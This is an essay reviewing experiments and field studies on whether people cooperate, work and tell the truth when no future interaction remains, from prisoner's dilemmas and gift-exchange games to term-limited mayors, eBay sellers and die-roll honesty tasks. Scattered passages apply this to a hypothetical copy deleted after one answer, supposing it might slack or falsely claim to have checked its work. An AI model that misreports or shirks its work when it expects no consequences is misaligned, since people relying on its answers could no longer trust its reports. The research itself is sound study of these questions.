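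Strategic cooperation need not involve much calculation either. For a later experiment, Reuben and Suetens (2018, *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*) designed a game in which imitating a reciprocator always lowered a player's expected earnings. The game had one period and a 50 percent chance of a second. A second mover who defected against a cooperator earned 50 points at once and at least 25 more if there was another period, for an expected total of at least 62.5. If she cooperated instead, she earned 37 at once and at most 50 in another period, for an expected total of at most 62, even if her partner was certain to cooperate again. In another version, mutual cooperation earned her only 30 points, and imitation lowered her expected total by at least 7.5.

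The students, at Northwestern University, played this game 16 times. In the last five, 19 percent of second movers' plans were still to return cooperation in the first period and defect in the second, but only 6 percent were in the version where this cost more. The cost therefore affected people's choices, but Reuben and Suetens found that it could not alone explain why so many chose the plan. One explanation they consider is that people follow a rule of thumb, learned over their lives, that treating someone well is usually worthwhile if you may meet them again. If so, people can lose a motive for cooperating when no future interaction remains, even if they never worked out what that interaction was worth.

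People also seem to know this about each other. *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?* (Johnsen and Kvaløy, 2014) used a trust game, in which one player sends money that grows in value and the other decides how much to send back. Some pairs knew they would play twice, while others did not expect the second meeting. Participants expected their partners to reciprocate strategically.

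### Have players just learned the game?

Contributions to a public goods game usually start at about half of what people could give and fall toward zero. This may be because each person learns that keeping a token pays better. If so, contributions are low in the last round only because people have had the most practice by then.

James Andreoni tested this in 1988 by announcing, after ten rounds of a public goods game, that the game would start again. Contributions jumped. They stayed higher in groups with fixed members but soon fell back in groups that changed every round. The jump, known as the restart effect, is hard to explain if players had simply learned that contributing doesn't pay. But it doesn't show that they were being kind, because a restart also gives selfish players a new future in which looking cooperative may benefit them. That explanation fits the changing groups less well,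 since their members could not build a reputation with anyone. They may have hoped that other people would make a fresh start too.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argued in 2013 that confusion explains much of what looks like kindness in these games. They found that people contributed similar amounts even when they did not know that their contributions benefited anyone else. Burton-Chellew later reported that a restart raised contributions even among people who knew they were grouped with computers.

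An experiment with a computer opponent also shows that people make many mistakes. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had 100 students play 24 prisoner's dilemmas against a program that cooperated until the student defected and then defected for the rest of the game. The students knew the program's rule and the chance of another round. Cooperating earned more than defecting only if that chance was above one half, as it was in a third of the games, yet students began 48 percent of the games by cooperating. Just over half of the students cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game. This could only lose them points, because the program would not cooperate again in that game, and no other person benefited.

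Some cooperation between people is therefore probably confusion too. But if learning alone caused the fall, people with the same amount of practice should contribute the same amount, however many rounds are left. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, make it possible to check this. They put 180 students at William & Mary into groups of four and gave each student five tokens a round. A student earned $1 for each token kept, while each token contributed paid 50 cents to every member of the group. Some groups knew that they would play six rounds and others that they would play eleven. For the rest, an experimenter rolled a die after every round, and the game ended on a six. The average contributions, in tokens, were:

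| Round | Six-round game | Eleven-round game | Random ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| 9 | – | 1.42 | 2.44 |
| 11 | – | 0.48 | 2.67 |

By round 6, every student had already played five rounds, but those in their last round contributed only about half as much as the others. Their contributions had fallen because the game was ending. Learning may explain the slow decline from 2.53 tokens to 2.07 in the eleven-round game, but not the later drop to 0.48.

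Two other results support the same conclusion. Players in the Tilburg experiment planned to cooperate less in the last period, and they did so from the first period on, before they had any experience of the game or of each other. Muller and colleagues (2008), as summarized by Reuben and Suetens, compared strategic behavior with learning in a two-period public goods game and found that strategic behavior explained more of the final fall in cooperation.

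### When players don't know where the end is

If cooperation falls because players know which round is last, hiding that round should prevent the fall. Anderson and colleagues hid it by using a die to decide whether play continued, with a five-in-six chance of another round. Full contribution can be an equilibrium under those odds, although the students never came close to it. They kept contributing about half of their tokens, with no final drop.

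Few groups lasted long enough to show this. Only five of the fifteen groups with a random ending reached round 6, and three reached round 11. Anderson and colleagues found that the surviving groups had not been unusually generous from the start. If anything, they had contributed less in round 3 than the groups whose games ended early.

The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is less uniform. Dal Bó found that people cooperate more when the ending is random, but Normann and Wallace (2012), according to Anderson and colleagues, found no significant difference between known, unknown and random endings. Experience may explain the disagreement. In a 2018 survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that cooperation is generally higher with random endings and that the gap widens as people play more. Beginners often cooperate at similar rates with known and random endings, because those with a known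 ending have not yet learned how it affects their partners.

Two earlier public goods studies only partly fit this pattern. Tan and Wei (2014) compared ten-round games with games that had a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. Average contributions did not differ significantly, but they dropped steeply near the end only when players knew when the game would end. Lugovskyy and colleagues (2017) had people play 15 short games in a row and also found no significant difference overall, although four-person groups contributed more when the ending was random.

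Players can also know that a game is finite without both being sure of the same last round. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player privately receives a number, one of which is the true length of the game and the other five too low. If the game lasts 15 rounds, one player sees 15 and the other sees 10. The player who sees 15 thinks the game will end after 15 or 20 rounds. The player who sees 10 thinks it will end after 10 or 15, and once round 11 begins, she knows it will end after 15. But she also knows that her partner still thinks there may be 20 rounds, so she can gain from cooperating up to round 14. Mutual cooperation until the second-to-last round is then an equilibrium even for selfish players, because backward induction works only if both are sure of the same last round. When researchers ran this game, many players cooperated beyond the round they had been given.

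In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) told 384 students in Jena that a game would last between 7 and 17 rounds and let each of them choose whether to learn the exact number. About 22 percent chose not to. When both players knew the length, cooperation fell from 38 percent in the second-to-last round to 14 percent in the last. When neither knew, it fell only from 33 to 30 percent. When only one player knew, that player tended to take advantage of the other in the last round.

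Pairs in which neither player knew the game's length cooperated more than informed pairs in round 1, but after round 4 they cooperated less until near the end. Bruttel and colleagues suggest that the uninformed players defected first because they worried that the last round would take them by surprise. However, the difference in the middle rounds was not statistically significant, and the two kinds of pairs earned about the same over the whole game. There were also very few uninformed pairs, and most of their members had chosen not to know the length. Bruttel and colleagues think such people may be more trusting, which could explain why they cooperated more in round 1 even if ignorance had no effect.

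### Guessing the last round

Players who don't know which round is the last can still cooperate for a while and then defect in the round they guess will be last, which Duffy and colleagues call sniping. If the guess is right, the player gains from defecting and the partner can't respond. In the study's 24 games, a student who knew every ending could have earned 4,680 points, compared with 4,050 for the best policy without that knowledge. But the chance of another round never changed within a game, so if a student was right to cooperate in round 1, cooperating was also right in every later round. Few of the students who tried sniping earned more than 4,050 points.

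Seven students followed this pattern in at least 7 of the 17 games that went past one round. Only one of them ever made the mistake of cooperating after defecting, so the others probably followed the pattern deliberately. Students with higher scores on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to snipe. Sniping may also explain the round 5 dip among groups with a random ending in the public goods game, since a game that ends when a die lands on six lasts six rounds on average.

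These results also help separate the two explanations for the end-game effect. The students knew that the computer would cooperate for as long as they did, so they had no reason to expect less of it as the game went on. Cooperation still became less common in later rounds. Between two people, a loss of trust could have caused the same decline, but here the most likely reason is that some students thought the game was about to end.

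### Meeting a partner only once

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the natural baseline for a person who meets a partner only once. In David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments from 1958 to 1992, the average cooperation rate was a little under half. That is probably too high for two strangers who meet once in silence, because it includes games in which people could talk first, which raises cooperation considerably. Bruttel and colleagues go further and call substantial cooperation in one-off games a "myth", which they attribute to experiments where the payoff from mutual cooperation is unrealistically high compared with that from mutual defection.

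An average of this kind also includes people who defect only because they fear that the other player will. The second mover in a sequential game has no such fear if her partner has already cooperated, so she is the closer comparison for a copy that has a question to answer. The Tilburg experiment includes such choices. In the first period, the partners had no history together, so a second mover who chose for the case in which the game ended there was in effect choosing for a one-shot game.

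Over all periods of that experiment, 21 percent of second movers returned cooperation when no further interaction would follow. In the later experiment at Northwestern, 19 percent of experienced second movers did so in the final period. That figure was the same whether returning cooperation cost them 13 points or 20, although the imitators in the same games cooperated much less often at the higher cost. Each version had only about 35 second movers, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, one would expect the figure to stay the same if these people were following a principle rather than weighing the cost each time.

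## Do workers stop trying in their last period of employment?

Workers in laboratory labor markets often cut their effort in the last period, but enough of them keep working to hold average effort well above the minimum. The evidence from real jobs is less consistent. Politicians who cannot run again tend to perform worse, researchers disagree about chief executives who are about to leave, and some factories have become more productive after their owners announced plans to close them.

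### The tenth period of a ten-period job

The Tilburg and Northwestern students who moved second could only cooperate or defect, and about four in five defected when no further interaction would follow. Workers in Gächter and Falk's gift-exchange game could also choose effort levels between the minimum of 0.1 and the maximum of 1.0.

In Gächter and Falk's *Reputation or Reciprocity?* (2001), the working-paper version of that Vienna study, firms paid almost the same wages in pairs that stayed together for ten periods as in one-shot pairs. But workers gave more effort to a firm they would meet again in period 2 and in periods 5 through 9.

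In period 10 their effort dropped sharply. If the last period made no difference, a fall this consistent would occur in only about two of every thousand such experiments (p = 0.002). Effort fell only to about the level of the one-shot pairs, which averaged 0.41. At a wage of 60, a worker who chooses an effort of 0.4 earns 36 units and the firm earns 24. At the minimum effort, the worker earns 40 and the firm earns 6. So even in the last period, the average worker gave up some income to put in more than the minimum effort.

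The workers' effort most likely dropped because it could no longer affect a later wage. Lower pay doesn't explain the drop, since wages in period 10 were not significantly lower than in period 9. Workers also saw the wage before choosing how hard to work, so unlike the first movers at Tilburg, they had no reason to fear that a partner would let them down. Tiredness doesn't explain the drop either, because the workers who changed partners played just as many periods and showed no such trend.

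Workers in lasting pairs gave about as much effort in the final period as strangers did, so any gratitude from the nine earlier periods seems to have added little. However, only 28 workers were in lasting pairs, and a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Who stops and who carries on

To find out which workers were behind the drop, Gächter and Falk tested whether each worker's effort over the ten periods rose with the wage, requiring a correlation significant at the 1 percent level. Workers who passed this test counted as reciprocators if they still gave more than the minimum effort in period 10, and as imitators if they gave only the minimum. Workers who failed the test and gave the minimum in period 10 counted as plain egoists.

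By these rules, 48 percent were reciprocators, 20 percent imitators and 21 percent egoists, or about twelve, five and six people. Three workers could not be classified because in the last period they got either no offer or the lowest possible one. Among the workers who met a new firm each time, 53 percent were reciprocators, and 20 percent chose the minimum effort in at least six of the ten periods. The prospect of later wages therefore does not seem to have destroyed workers' willingness to make an effort when that prospect was gone. By contrast, reciprocity almost disappeared in another experiment, in which Fehr and Gächter (2000) let firms announce a wage cut for workers caught shirking.

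The share of imitators depends heavily on the test. Gächter and Falk tried a second one, which workers passed if their effort moved in the same direction as the wage in at least five of the nine changes between periods. This raised the share of reciprocators only to 56 percent but doubled the share of imitators to 40 percent, probably because some workers classified as egoists under the first test had adjusted their effort as the wage rose and fell.

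A worker could be labelled a "reciprocator" without keeping up the same effort to the end, since an effort of 0.2, which costs only one unit, would be enough. On the other hand, a reciprocator who received a very low wage in period 10 might respond with the minimum effort and be counted as selfish. The averages suggest that most reciprocators did much more than the label required. If eleven of about 25 workers chose 0.1, the others must have averaged roughly 0.6 for the group to end near 0.4. The lower average therefore combines some workers who stopped almost completely with others who carried on at a fairly high level.

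Forty of the workers, half of them in lasting pairs, then played a second set of ten periods with new partners. In the lasting pairs, average effort rose from 0.47 in the first set to 0.52 in the second, and it still fell suddenly in the last period. The drop did not move forward to period 9 or 8, as it might have if the workers had behaved like Selten and Stoecker's students in Bielefeld, who learned to defect earlier as they gained experience. But the workers went through only two endings, and the shift in Bielefeld became measurable only from the 13th game.

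Effort in the lasting pairs also tended to rise before the final drop, most clearly in the second set. In the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, effort should stay level or decline, because a good reputation is worth less as the end approaches. Gächter and Falk suggest that firms and workers built up trust in small steps, with each good period justifying a slightly more generous one. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can't build trust this way, because they can only cooperate fully or not at all.

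### A market where firms can replace their workers

*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) describes an experimental market in which workers could lose their jobs to someone else, which was not possible in the Vienna experiment. The market had seven firms and ten workers, so at least three workers were unemployed in every period. A firm could offer a contract to all workers or privately to one, stating a wage and the effort it wanted. Only the wage was binding. Everyone knew that the market would run for exactly 15 periods.

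*Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011), a later paper that reuses the data, gives the payoffs. Effort ran from 1 to 10, and the firm earned ten times the effort minus the wage. At a wage of 40, a firm made 30 points if its worker chose an effort of 7 and lost 30 if the worker chose 1. An unemployed worker got 5 points. The participants were students in Zurich, and the instructions used the terms buyer, seller and quality to reduce the influence of ideas about how employees ought to behave.

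In one version of the experiment in *On Reputation* (Fehr, Brown and Zehnder, 2008), participants kept the same identification number throughout, so a firm could rehire a worker who had done well. In another, the computer shuffled the numbers every period, so nobody could recognize a former partner. Average effort was 6.9 with fixed numbers and 3.3 with shuffled ones. The difference was already significant in the first two periods, before anyone had lost a job for shirking, so many workers seem to have understood immediately how valuable a good record would be.

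Firms with fixed numbers offered good workers another well-paid contract and usually offered poor ones nothing. About half of all trades were in relationships of four periods or more. When an outside authority enforced the promised effort, firms had much less reason to keep the same worker, and nine in ten trades were in relationships of one or two periods.

Fehr and colleagues then compare each worker's average effort in periods 1 to 14 with the same worker's effort in period 15. A number of workers chose the minimum effort of 1 in period 15, and many of them had worked rather hard until then, as an imitator would. Others still chose effort high enough to make generous wages profitable. But this comparison sorts workers by a single choice, so someone who wasn't paying attention in period 15 and repeated the effort from period 14 would look like a reciprocator.

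*Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2008), an earlier version of the later paper, reports an experiment with the market reversed. There were ten firms and seven workers, so a worker who shirked could easily find another employer. Effort still fell sharply toward the end when participants kept fixed ID numbers, but not when the numbers were shuffled. Participants in both versions knew the session was about to finish, but only those with fixed numbers had a reputation that was about to lose its value.

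Workers in the reversed market turned down 28 percent of the offers to stay with their firm, compared with 2 percent in the original market, but their average effort was almost as high, at 6.7. Fear of unemployment therefore did not explain their effort. Firms paid their own proven workers more than a newcomer could get, and part of the effort was a response to wages that competition had raised.

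In *Can Relational Contracts Survive Stochastic Interruptions?*, Linardi and Camerer (2010) reproduced the original market's basic pattern with two other groups of participants. Private contracts with a known worker again produced high quality, and public offers produced low quality.

### Where workers have less to lose, or firms less to gain

The end of a job can change effort only if the prospect of further work had raised it before. That prospect apparently did not raise effort in *When No Bad Deed Goes Punished* (Davies and Fafchamps, 2015), an experiment that assigned 304 students at universities in Accra to be employers or workers. They played games of five periods, and where effort was not enforced, workers chose among three levels. The highest level cost the worker 6 points and earned the employer 40, while the lowest cost the worker nothing and earned the employer 5.

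Some workers chose very low effort, and their employers kept offering them high wages, often at a loss. Letting employers see how a worker had treated other employers made no significant difference. A selfish worker who is offered high wages regardless of effort has as little reason to try in period 1 as in period 5. Culture is only one possible explanation, because the experiment differed from the one in Zurich in several ways, including shorter games and open talk of employers and workers. Still, the result is evidence against treating the Zurich pattern as universal.

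Reciprocators can also be too few to keep an arrangement going. In the shuffled version of the original Zurich market, an average effort of 3.3 earned the firm 33 points before wages, so the firm profited at any wage below that. Fehr and colleagues summarize a credit market, studied by Fehr and Zehnder in 2008, that was harder to sustain. Borrowers could choose a wasteful, risky project or keep the money after a success. Lenders saw only whether they were repaid, so they could not tell bad luck from dishonesty.

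When lenders could not recognize borrowers, a considerable share of borrowers still repaid, but too few to make lending profitable. Lending gradually declined, and in the last of the 20 periods only 17 percent of the possible loans took place. When borrowers had fixed identities, at least 74 percent of the possible loans took place in each of the first 19 periods. Someone who asks a copy a question may be in a position more like that of these lenders than that of the firms in the labor market, because a wrong answer can come from carelessness or from the difficulty of the question.

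Even anonymous workers may have a reputation to protect. Healy (2007) proposed that firms stereotype, taking one worker's behavior as evidence about all the others. Shirking by one worker then lowers future wages for every worker, including the one who shirked. In his experiments with anonymous partners, people cooperated early on when the payoffs were favorable and reverted to the selfish outcome in the final period, which fits this account. Copies of a single human would be an extreme case, since one copy's careless answer really is evidence about the rest. But by the same logic, a copy that cares only about its own rewards gains nothing from protecting the reputation the others will have after it is deleted.

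### Short jobs and last terms in office

Several researchers have hired people for brief jobs, such as entering data, stuffing envelopes and planting trees, with no follow-up expected, so the whole job is in effect a last period. In the experiments that Fehr and colleagues review, workers produced substantially less when they were paid less than promised, but paying them more often had only a small effect. Among people hired to promote a newspaper, a raise increased effort only for those who had thought the previous wage unfairly low. In another job, a wrapped gift raised output much more than cash of the same value.

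These workers responded to how an employer treated them, even though they had little to gain from it later. The experiments compared different wages but did not include a group with the same wage and a future in the job, so they do not measure how much the lack of a future reduced effort.

Term limits come closer to such a measure, because the law sets the end of the job regardless of how well someone does it. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, studied Brazilian mayors, who may serve only two terms in a row. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. First-term mayors, who could still run again, misappropriated 27 percent less than second-term mayors.

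First-term and second-term mayors differ in more than whether they can run again. Second-term mayors have had four more years to learn how to steal, and they have also won an extra election. If voters tend to remove corrupt mayors, those in their second term should be more honest, and the comparison would understate the effect of the term limit. The gap in corruption remained when Ferraz and Finan accounted for experience and when they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. It was larger where citizens had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption, so the prospect of re-election apparently mattered most where little else discouraged corruption.

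Term limits for governors have varied among American states, which offers another way to separate the incentive of re-election from voters' selection of competent governors. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) compared governors who had served equally long but differed in whether they could run again. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under those who could run again. Re-elected governors also did better than first-term governors when neither could run again, which suggests that voters select for competence. A simple comparison of first and last terms mixes these two effects, which work in opposite directions.

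Attendance is a better measure of effort in the narrow sense than growth or theft. John Lott found in *Political Cheating* (1987) that retiring members of the US House of Representatives voted less often, but in much the same way as before. Rothenberg and Sanders (2000), in *Severing the Electoral Connection*, found that departing members also changed how they voted. Both studies suggest that members work less before they leave, but their findings conflict on whether these politicians had held their positions out of conviction or to please voters.

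### Chief executives before they leave

A chief executive who is about to leave may work as hard as ever, but on the wrong things. Accounting rules generally treat research spending as a cost in the year the company spends it, while the resulting products and profits may come years later. An executive with one year left and a bonus tied to that year's profit can therefore gain by cutting research, and the successor bears the consequences.

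Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem*, found that chief executives in industries that depend on research spent less on it in their final years in the job. The reduction was smaller for executives who owned more of their company's stock, whose price can reflect profits that arrive after they leave.

Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover*, offered a different explanation. A company that is doing badly is more likely both to cut its research budget and to change its chief executive, so spending could be low before a departure even if the executive never thought about leaving. They concluded that poor performance explained most of the changes in spending around a departure, and that any deliberate manipulation was probably confined to companies already in difficulty. Dechow and Sloan had also checked for poor performance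 and found no sign that it was responsible.

The disagreement is hard to settle because companies do not assign departure dates at random. An executive's last year may also be the first year of a planned handover, when it is reasonable to leave large new projects to the successor. These studies are therefore weaker evidence for an end-game effect than the studies of term limits, where the departure date does not depend on performance.

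### Factories that are about to close

In *Workers' Last Performance*, Bergman and Wigblad (1999) described factories where output per worker rose between the announcement that the factory would close and its final day. End-game reasoning predicts a fall, because workers know roughly when their jobs will end and good work will no longer earn them a promotion there. Bergman, Wigblad and their colleague Hansson called the rise the closedown effect, and Hansson and Wigblad examined it further in *Pyrrhic Victories* (2006).

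Their main explanation is that once managers know a plant will close, they turn their attention elsewhere and supervise its daily work less closely. The workers then have more freedom to organize the work themselves, and they often know better than anyone what has been slowing it down. On this account, the closure removes obstacles to the work as well as one reason to do it. Pride may also play a part, since a record month lets workers show that the decision to close was a mistake.

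Rising productivity in closing factories is a difficulty for the simple prediction that workers stop trying, but the studies cannot show how much harder anyone worked. Productivity is output divided by hours or workers, and a closing factory can raise it without any extra effort. It can stop training recruits, developing new products and doing maintenance that would bring benefits only later. It may also shut its least productive lines first, which raises the average for those that remain. In addition, these cases attracted attention because their results were surprising, and factories where output declined are less likely to have been written up.

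Workers can also still be rewarded after the announcement. They may receive a bonus for staying to the end, or hope that good figures will persuade the owners to change their minds. Their colleagues will also be looking for work, perhaps in the same town, and may later be able to recommend them. These motives are strategic, since they depend on what workers expect to gain later. The greater freedom and the pride do not depend on later gains, so they are the parts of the closedown effect that could carry over to someone with no future at all.

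Effort can fall during a notice period even if the lack of a future with the employer has little to do with it. A worker dismissed alone, rather than with colleagues, may feel unfairly treated and work less for that reason, as the temporary workers did when their wages were cut. Someone who resigned to take a better job may have no such grievance but may already be distracted by the new job.

### What a departing worker still has to lose

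The last day of a job is seldom a last round in the game-theory sense. Fehr and colleagues describe an experiment in which every firm could see the past wages and effort of every worker in the market. Average effort in periods 7 to 13 was about 9 out of 10, so a record that other employers can read is a strong reason to work well. In real labor markets, employers get some of this information from reference letters. The next employer can then reward work done for the previous one, so a worker who expects to need a reference has a reason to be careful until the day they leave.

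A retiring worker has no next employer to impress. Fehr and colleagues mention mandatory retirement as a case where both sides can foresee the end of the job perfectly, much as in a game with a fixed number of rounds. But a retiring worker may still have a pension or other deferred pay that serious misconduct could put at risk. Former colleagues remain friends or neighbors, and some will have to finish whatever the retiree left undone. Likewise, a mayor who has reached the term limit can still run for another office or be imprisoned for misconduct.

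A copy that is deleted after one answer has none of these ties. If they help keep departing workers careful, a selfish copy would slack more than evidence from real jobs suggests. The anonymous workers in Vienna are closer to the copy's situation, because their partners could not identify them and could not reward or punish them after period 10. Unlike the copy, they could later spend whatever they saved by slacking.

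## Do people still tell the truth and keep rules when nothing can catch up with them?

Workers in the Vienna experiment couldn't hide slacking, because a firm could work out a worker's effort from its own earnings. A person who answers a question can stop early and falsely claim to have checked everything. Experiments on cooperation don't measure how readily people would tell such a lie, and someone who puts nothing into a common pot may still refuse to lie about it. When a lie can never be discovered, people on average lie much less than would be profitable. But some people who profit from misleading a partner tell the truth for a while to make a later lie more convincing.

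### An adviser who tells the truth until a lie pays

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modeled a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. A promise to be honest proves nothing, because a dishonest adviser can make the same promise. An adviser becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also worked out when an adviser benefits from exploiting that reputation.

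A two-round example shows the reasoning. In each round, an adviser makes a recommendation, and the client either follows it or does nothing. Eighty percent of advisers always tell the truth. The other 20 percent have interests opposed to the client's, so they gain whatever the client loses by following a false recommendation and lose whatever the client gains by following a true one. The stake is 1 point in round 1 and 5 points in round 2. After each round, the client finds out whether the recommendation was true.

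An opposed adviser who lies in round 1 gains 1 point, but the client then ignores the second recommendation, so the total is 1. An opposed adviser who tells the truth in round 1 loses 1 point, but the client then follows the second recommendation too. Lying in round 2 gains the adviser 5, for a better total of 4. The client can't learn anything from round 1, because both kinds of adviser tell the truth in it, so the chance that the adviser is honest is still 80 percent. If both rounds had a stake of 1 point, waiting to lie would give a total of 0, so the opposed adviser would lie at once. Waiting is better only if the second stake is more than twice the first.

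An adviser may also save the lie for the last round simply because it is the last. Suppose both stakes are 1 point, but the adviser also earns a fee of 2 points whenever the client follows the advice. Lying in round 1 earns 3 points and ends the relationship. Telling the truth in round 1 and lying in round 2 earns 1 + 3 = 4 points. If there were a third round, the adviser would put off the lie until then. Like an imitator in the gift-exchange game, this adviser tells the truth only while there is later income to protect.

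Researchers in Paris had 417 participants play a longer game of this kind in sessions held between 2007 and 2019. In each of 20 periods, a sender knew whether the right answer was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number between 0 and 1. Receivers earned more the closer their number was to the right answer, and human senders earned more the further away it was. Period 5 counted five times as much as any other period. The researchers interpreted the results with a theory of deception that Ettinger and Jehiel had published in 2010.

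Of every ten senders, eight were people and two were computers that always told the truth. Receivers knew this, and they learned after each period whether the message had been true. In the main version, they also knew that human senders lied about half the time over the whole game, but not what those senders wanted. The software enforced this rate by giving each human sender a quota of 9 to 11 false messages.

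About 28 percent of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in period 5. If everyone had been fully rational and had expected others to be too, only about 14 percent would have done this. Senders who did this earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who had lied sooner. Among receivers who had seen four true messages, 57 percent trusted the sender at least as much in period 5 as before, and only 24 percent became more cautious.

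The researchers explain this trust by a simple error, which is that receivers ignore a human sender's special reason to tell the truth before period 5 and lie in it. A receiver who thinks that people lie at random half the time would expect only one human sender in 16 to tell the truth four times running. After four true messages, that receiver would see an 80 percent chance of facing a computer and only a 10 percent chance of a lie in period 5. Receivers learned from being deceived, and the tactic was less common, at 19 percent, when they knew what the senders wanted. In that version, it was no longer more profitable from the third game on.

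In the sessions without a quota, 46 percent of human senders' messages were false. That is close to the 50 percent that the theory predicts for selfish senders, so the senders showed little reluctance to lie. However, they were playing against an opponent in a game where lying was an ordinary move, like bluffing in poker.

When the game stopped after period 5, so that the most valuable period was also the last, only 5 percent of human senders used the tactic. About 3 percent would have done so if they had tossed a coin for every message. Receivers trusted messages less in this short version, which left senders with less trust to exploit, but neither of the theories the researchers considered explains the result. People did save lies for a valuable moment in the middle of a game, but this experiment does not support the idea that they save them for the end.

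### Sellers who are about to leave eBay

Buyers on the auction site eBay rate sellers after a sale, and a good record brings in more customers. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) assembled the histories of individual sellers to find out how much these ratings matter. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales typically went from growing by 5 percent to shrinking by 8 percent. Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

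Sobel's theory would predict this. A seller who has decided to leave no longer needs a good record and can send the last few buyers shoddy goods, or none at all. It also fits the theory that later complaints arrive faster, because a seller with a damaged record has less to protect.

But complaints could also lead sellers to quit. A seller who is ill, short of money or losing interest may send parcels late, collect complaints and then give up. A negative rating shows that a buyer was unhappy, but not whether the seller cheated or was merely disorganized. The rise in complaints before exit is therefore consistent with sellers exploiting their reputations before they leave, but it doesn't establish how many treated buyers badly on purpose.

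### A die roll that nobody else can see

To study honesty without reputation, researchers need a lie that nobody can detect. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) asked people to roll a die in private and report the number. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters could not see the die, so anyone could claim a 5 without risk.

The experimenters can't tell whether any one person lied, but they know roughly what an honest group would report. When 120 people each roll a die once, about 20 should get a 5. If 40 report a 5, roughly 20 of those reports are probably false.

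Many researchers have since used this task or a version with coins. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies and found that people lie "surprisingly little". In these studies, 44,390 people in 47 countries made about 270,000 reports. To compare different tasks, they placed every report on a scale where 0 is what honest people would earn on average and 1 is the highest possible payment. The average report was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

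In a task that pays between nothing and $1, for example, the average payment would be 50 cents if everyone were honest and $1 if everyone lied as much as they could. The actual average is about 62 cents. Some people lied as much as they could, some lied a little and some didn't lie at all. In die-roll tasks, people reported the second-best number more often than chance would predict, so some of them apparently lied without claiming the top payment.

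The most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, but the amount made almost no difference to how much people lied. Practice did not turn people into liars either. In experiments where people reported many coin tosses, Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than 1 in 20 claimed the winning side every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, students learned over many games to defect near the end.

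### Being honest and looking honest

A person might tell the truth about the die because lying feels wrong, or because a high number would look suspicious. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to tell such motives apart.

In one experiment, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the high-paying result. Reporting a high draw looks more suspicious when only 10 percent of draws are high than when 60 percent are. When the researchers raised the share of high draws from 10 to 60 percent, the proportion of people who lied about a low draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. A person who cared only about telling the truth would have had the same reason to be honest in both cases.

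In another, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could check each report afterward. People overstated their results significantly less than when nobody could check. The procedure kept participants anonymous so that they would not fear losing money or future invitations over a lie. Even so, they seem to have cared that someone could know a lie had been told.

Abeler and colleagues compared these results with the predictions of many possible explanations. Only two models matched the results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. Neither wish requires a later reward, but the second requires an audience, which may be only an experimenter who will never learn the person's name.

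They also tested whether people lie more when they think that others do. Describing different imaginary results to different groups shifted people's estimates of how often others reported the high-paying result by more than 20 percentage points, but hardly changed what people reported themselves. Cooperation, by contrast, falls partly because people expect less of their partners. Honesty in this task seems to depend less on what other people do, perhaps because what a truthful person earns doesn't depend on anyone else's choice.

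These experiments are limited as evidence about people with no future, partly because the stakes were small. Raising them from a few cents to $50 had no effect, but someone who gives up $50 to avoid lying might still not give up a year's income. The participants also had to live with the memory of what they did. Abeler and colleagues mention self-image as one possible reason why lying is unpleasant in itself, since a person who lies about a die roll will remember both the real number and the false one. Part of what looks like honesty without a future could be a wish to avoid that memory.

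The die-roll task also makes honesty easy, because people can see the true number and reporting it takes no work. An honest answer to a hard question includes admitting what one has not checked. *The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, also covers other tasks, including sender-receiver games and puzzles that people score themselves. It describes earlier findings on when people behave dishonestly as partly contradictory, so the steady results from dice and coins may not carry over to every kind of lie.

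### A game world that was about to be deleted

In the winter of 2011–12, the Korean company XLGames ran an eleven-week test of ArcheAge, an online game in which thousands of people share a medieval fantasy world. Players could fight, trade, farm, build houses and join guilds. At the end of the test, the company would delete every character and its possessions. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, analyzed about 275 million records of what 81,174 players did. The title reverses a saying attributed to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if the world ended tomorrow.

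The game allowed some kinds of combat but penalized players for murder, defined as killing a character of their own race. Those penalties meant little once the characters were about to disappear. The ratio of murders to permitted battle kills was high at first, then fell, and rose again in about the last third of the test. A drop in permitted kills could explain part of that last rise, because players fought each other less often after the fifth week.

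Kang and colleagues found no general breakdown of order. Only 334 players committed a murder in the last two weeks, or 0.4 percent of everyone who had joined the test, though many of the others had already left. Some of the 334 had been killing throughout, while one group became much more violent toward the end.

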